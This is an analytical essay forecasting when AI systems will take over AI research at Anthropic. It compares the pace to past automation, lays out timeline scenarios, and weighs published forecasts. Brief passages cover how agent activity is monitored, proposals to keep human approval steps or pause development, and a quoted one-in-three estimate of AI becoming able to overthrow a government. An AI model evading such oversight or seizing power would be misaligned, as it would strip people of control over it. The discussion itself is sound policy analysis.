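Models are becoming good enough for new tasks much faster than tractors did. Manufacturers took 23 years to get from the first gasoline tractors to the Farmall, which could weed corn. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, and previously doubled every seven. For Claude, that length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

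It is less clear that a model's judgment improves as it handles longer tasks. According to Todd, many people expect a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks to manage several months soon. A reader of the post objected that a junior programmer who can finish a major feature alone is not necessarily ready to guide a million-line project. If choosing research problems is a similar skill, the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

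Differences among users should matter less in AI laboratories than they did among farms or mills, since everyone in a laboratory can get the same model on the same day. The main differences are between tasks, and between companies with better and worse models. A single organization can still switch slowly, as some of the railroads Mansfield studied did, but Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in 15 months.

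### Reorganisation and demand

Much of a laboratory's work is already done in files that an AI system can read and change, so reorganising that work should be easier than rearranging the machines in a factory. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing over tasks is quite different from automating a whole process.

Narayanan's main evidence is ordinary software development. On many teams, AI can now write nearly all the code, but the teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. A year ago, many people expected this degree of automation to greatly increase output and make software engineers obsolete. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task people understand well enough to specify, leaving people the work between those tasks, which is hard to describe but still essential.

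This evidence better supports the claim that some human work will remain than any estimate of how long it will last. Factories used electric motors for decades before output per hour jumped, so we can infer little about the next five years from one year without an upheaval. Laboratories also have more reason than most software companies to study the work between tasks, and they can train their own models to do that work.

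Demand for research is clearly still growing, since Anthropic has more new ideas than it can pursue. But Anthropic also suggests that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and might one day do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. In the last case, a laboratory's demand for research would have to grow 1,000-fold to keep the same number of people busy.

### What researchers do now

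Until about 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote their own code and documents. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. Agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, so engineers spend their time directing and reviewing the agents' work. One employee says that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

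Most of these people seem to have learned their new role by doing it, which was easier for those who already had the judgment it requires. Junior researchers have less opportunity to develop that judgment if Claude does the tasks they used to learn from. They may also get less help from colleagues. Another employee described small favors, such as helping someone get a script running, as a "gift economy" that made people aware of one another. Claude is faster, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration".

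The human computers in California had better prospects while they sat near the engineers, so this loss of contact could matter. A laboratory might eventually have too few people who can judge research. But that shortage would take years to become serious, and if AI can do the judging by 2028, today's senior researchers will be enough until then.

Reviewing may be a temporary job. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and by May 2026 many of them thought it roughly was. They would then only review code, and review is already a bottleneck. Software does most of the monitoring of agents, and IT之家 reports that this software flags only one or two of every thousand agent activities for further review.

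Anthropic thinks AI will most likely automate much of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. If AI became able to build its own successors, people would mainly verify the work of what the company calls a "virtual lab". Learning to review agents' work would then protect researchers' jobs only as long as someone wanted a person to verify it.

### Keeping people on purpose

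A company or government could keep people involved in the research by requiring human approval for certain steps. It could also slow the models' progress, which would postpone crossover and keep people useful for longer. The approval rule would matter most after AI has reached crossover for all the work.

Human approval takes up a larger share of research time as AI gets faster. If a cycle of experiments takes nine hours of machine time and one hour of human approval, removing the approval would make the cycle about 11% faster. If the machine time falls to one hour, removing the approval would double the speed. Elevator operators cost buildings a wage but hardly slowed the elevators, so their long survival may overstate how easy it would be for a laboratory to keep human approval by choice.

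A laboratory that kept its approval steps could therefore fall behind one that dropped them. That makes a rule for all laboratories, or an agreement among them, more likely to last than one company's policy. Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would mostly change who leads.

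An agreement to pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification is especially difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic points out that countries have built verification systems for other technologies, such as for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but these took decades.

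Slowing down has substantial support inside the industry. Clark describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees, including senior people at the major Western laboratories, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't yet commit anyone to slowing down.

In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Patel (2026) interviewed the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, Christiano argued that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He saw a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

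Narayanan is much less worried about sudden change, but also wants people to stay in the process. He thinks they do not need to be involved in every task if they can oversee the process at enough points. He would rather have governments regulate fully closed loops, in which AI improves AI without people, than limit computing power. Such a law could delay human exit indefinitely while still letting AI do nearly all the work.

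### A fast, a middle and a slow version

A rough calculation shows how much each remaining delay could matter. It adds the time for AI to lead 90% of the work, the time for AI to master the hardest remaining tasks, and the time that people stay by choice. The calculation starts in August 2026, when Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development.

On a logistic curve that ends at 100%, going from 26% to 90% takes about three-quarters of the full takeover time. In the fast version, the takeover time is 7.4 months, as implied by the rise since February. In the middle version it is 14 months, roughly the figure for Claude's takeover of coding, and in the slow version it is three years, the figure for the tomato harvester.

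The timing is much harder to estimate for the most difficult tasks. In the fast version, these tasks continue the same curve, and AI-led work goes from 90% to 99% in another four months. The slow version allows ten years, about half as long as people could still help chess engines after Deep Blue.

The middle version relies on Anthropic's test of research judgment. In the five months to April 2026, the share of researchers' wrong turns that Claude improved on rose from 51% to 64%. For strong moves, the share was about 20%. If the odds of beating a strong move now improve at the same rate as the odds of beating a wrong turn did, Claude will beat half of strong moves by about May 2027 and 80% by June 2028. The 80% date is a year after AI-led work reaches 90% in the middle version. This estimate is very uncertain, because the test was so small that the true improvement could have been nearly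 twice as fast or close to zero.

The fast version allows no time for retention by choice. The middle version allows two years, which is a guess. The slow version allows ten years, about half as long as elevator operators kept their jobs after good automatic controls became available.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led work rises from 26% to 90% | 5.5 months | 10 months | 27 months |
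| AI masters the hardest tasks | 4 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| People stay by choice | No time | 2 years | 10 years |
| Research no longer needs people | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Late 2038 |
| Human exit | Mid-2027 | Mid-2030 | Late 2048 |

Changing one input at a time in the middle version shows which of them matter:

| Input changed | Human exit with the fast value | Human exit with the slow value |
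|---|---|---|
| Time for AI-led work to reach 90% | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |
| Time to master the hardest tasks | Late 2029 | Mid-2039 |
| Time that people stay by choice | Mid-2028 | Mid-2038 |

Retention moves the date of human exit the most, by ten years, but the hardest tasks move it almost as much. Which has the larger effect depends entirely on the two ten-year guesses. Retention could also matter much more than the table allows, since under a permanent retention rule humans would never exit. The speed at which AI-led work spreads, the only one of the three inputs that a laboratory has begun to publish, moves the date by less than two years.

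The fast version is best treated as a lower limit on how long replacement will take, because it extends a curve that already looked too steep by October 2026. Replacement could take longer than in the slow version, because AI might never master some of the work.

All three versions also assume that nobody slows AI development. Anthropic expects its published measures to change if laboratories coordinate on the pace of development, so such an agreement could lengthen every stage.

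### Current forecasts

The most detailed recent forecast, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), puts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to what Cotra calls parity. People might still add something at that point, so this milestone comes before human exit.

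They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, restricted to cases in which AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in models' ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
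| Extending the trend in Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how productive staff feel | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods are far from independent, since they mostly rely on METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains only 44% of the acceleration, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, not 1.7. That would be at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year, and the case for a date in early 2027 would be much weaker. On the other hand, most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speedup as AI automates more of the research, so their dates could be too late.

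The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, before 2029. By November, everyone in the group expected one in 2027. Even the member with the most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by then. METR's report was a good reason to change their minds, but another surprise that large could again move the date a long way.

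Todd changed his mind too. Earlier in the year, he thought AI was making researchers about 1.6 times as productive and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in three to four years if the trends continued, but thought an acceleration could bring it within one or two. He suggested watching, among other signs, whether the next models beat the trend on a broad index of capabilities, and METR's data suggest that Anthropic's did. By November, Mowshowitz reports, Todd's extrapolation had Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. In the middle version above, AI-led work reaches 90% around Todd's mid-2027 date, but the hardest tasks take another year.

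Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that they mainly disagree about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data, until years of progress take only months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20%, because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and expected faster research to quickly remove AI's other limitations, including its need for far more data than people need.

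Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, close to the slow version's date for research that no longer needs people. The two dates may not be comparable, because Erdil's seems to cover work in general, and AI research could be automated much earlier. His late date for full automation is also compatible with AI doing many tasks soon, and he expects rapid progress in the near term. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

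There is decent evidence that AI will start to lead most of the work at Anthropic in 2027. The evidence that it will replace the best human researchers by then is considerably weaker, because nobody has shown that models' judgment is improving as fast as their coding. Toner and colleagues concluded from their 2025 workshop that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

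### How well the comparison holds up

Several objections to using the past cases also apply to this calculation. Few cases are well studied, and their takeover times run from about three years to a century, which mostly widens the range of possible dates. The famous cases are also all successes, and correcting for this makes later dates, or no human exit at all, more likely.

Unlike horses, researchers help to build their replacements and can often decide which tasks to hand over. This probably speeds up the handover of routine work, because a researcher who dislikes debugging can give it to Claude the same day. It is more likely to delay the last stage, when senior staff would be deciding whether to give up their own jobs. Even then, pressure from other laboratories might matter more than their preferences.

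A model is also much easier to copy than a tractor. Every tractor took steel and factory time, but once a laboratory has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. This favors faster replacement than in any of the physical cases, at least until the laboratory runs out of chips.

The most important difference between AI and earlier technologies is that none of the earlier ones did much to improve itself. Cotra warns that if AI's contribution to research keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a strong reason to expect earlier dates, but how much earlier depends on whether better AI can make up for limited compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

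Research also gets harder as the easiest ideas run out, whereas an acre of land was about as hard to plough in 1940 as in 1910. This is a reason to expect later dates.

Narayanan adds that science as a whole can slow down even as individual scientists become more productive, and that AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge. The Claude agents in Anthropic's safety experiment converged on similar ideas when people did not give them different starting points. If the same thing happens across a laboratory, people could remain useful for choosing unusual directions even after AI becomes better at most steps of research.
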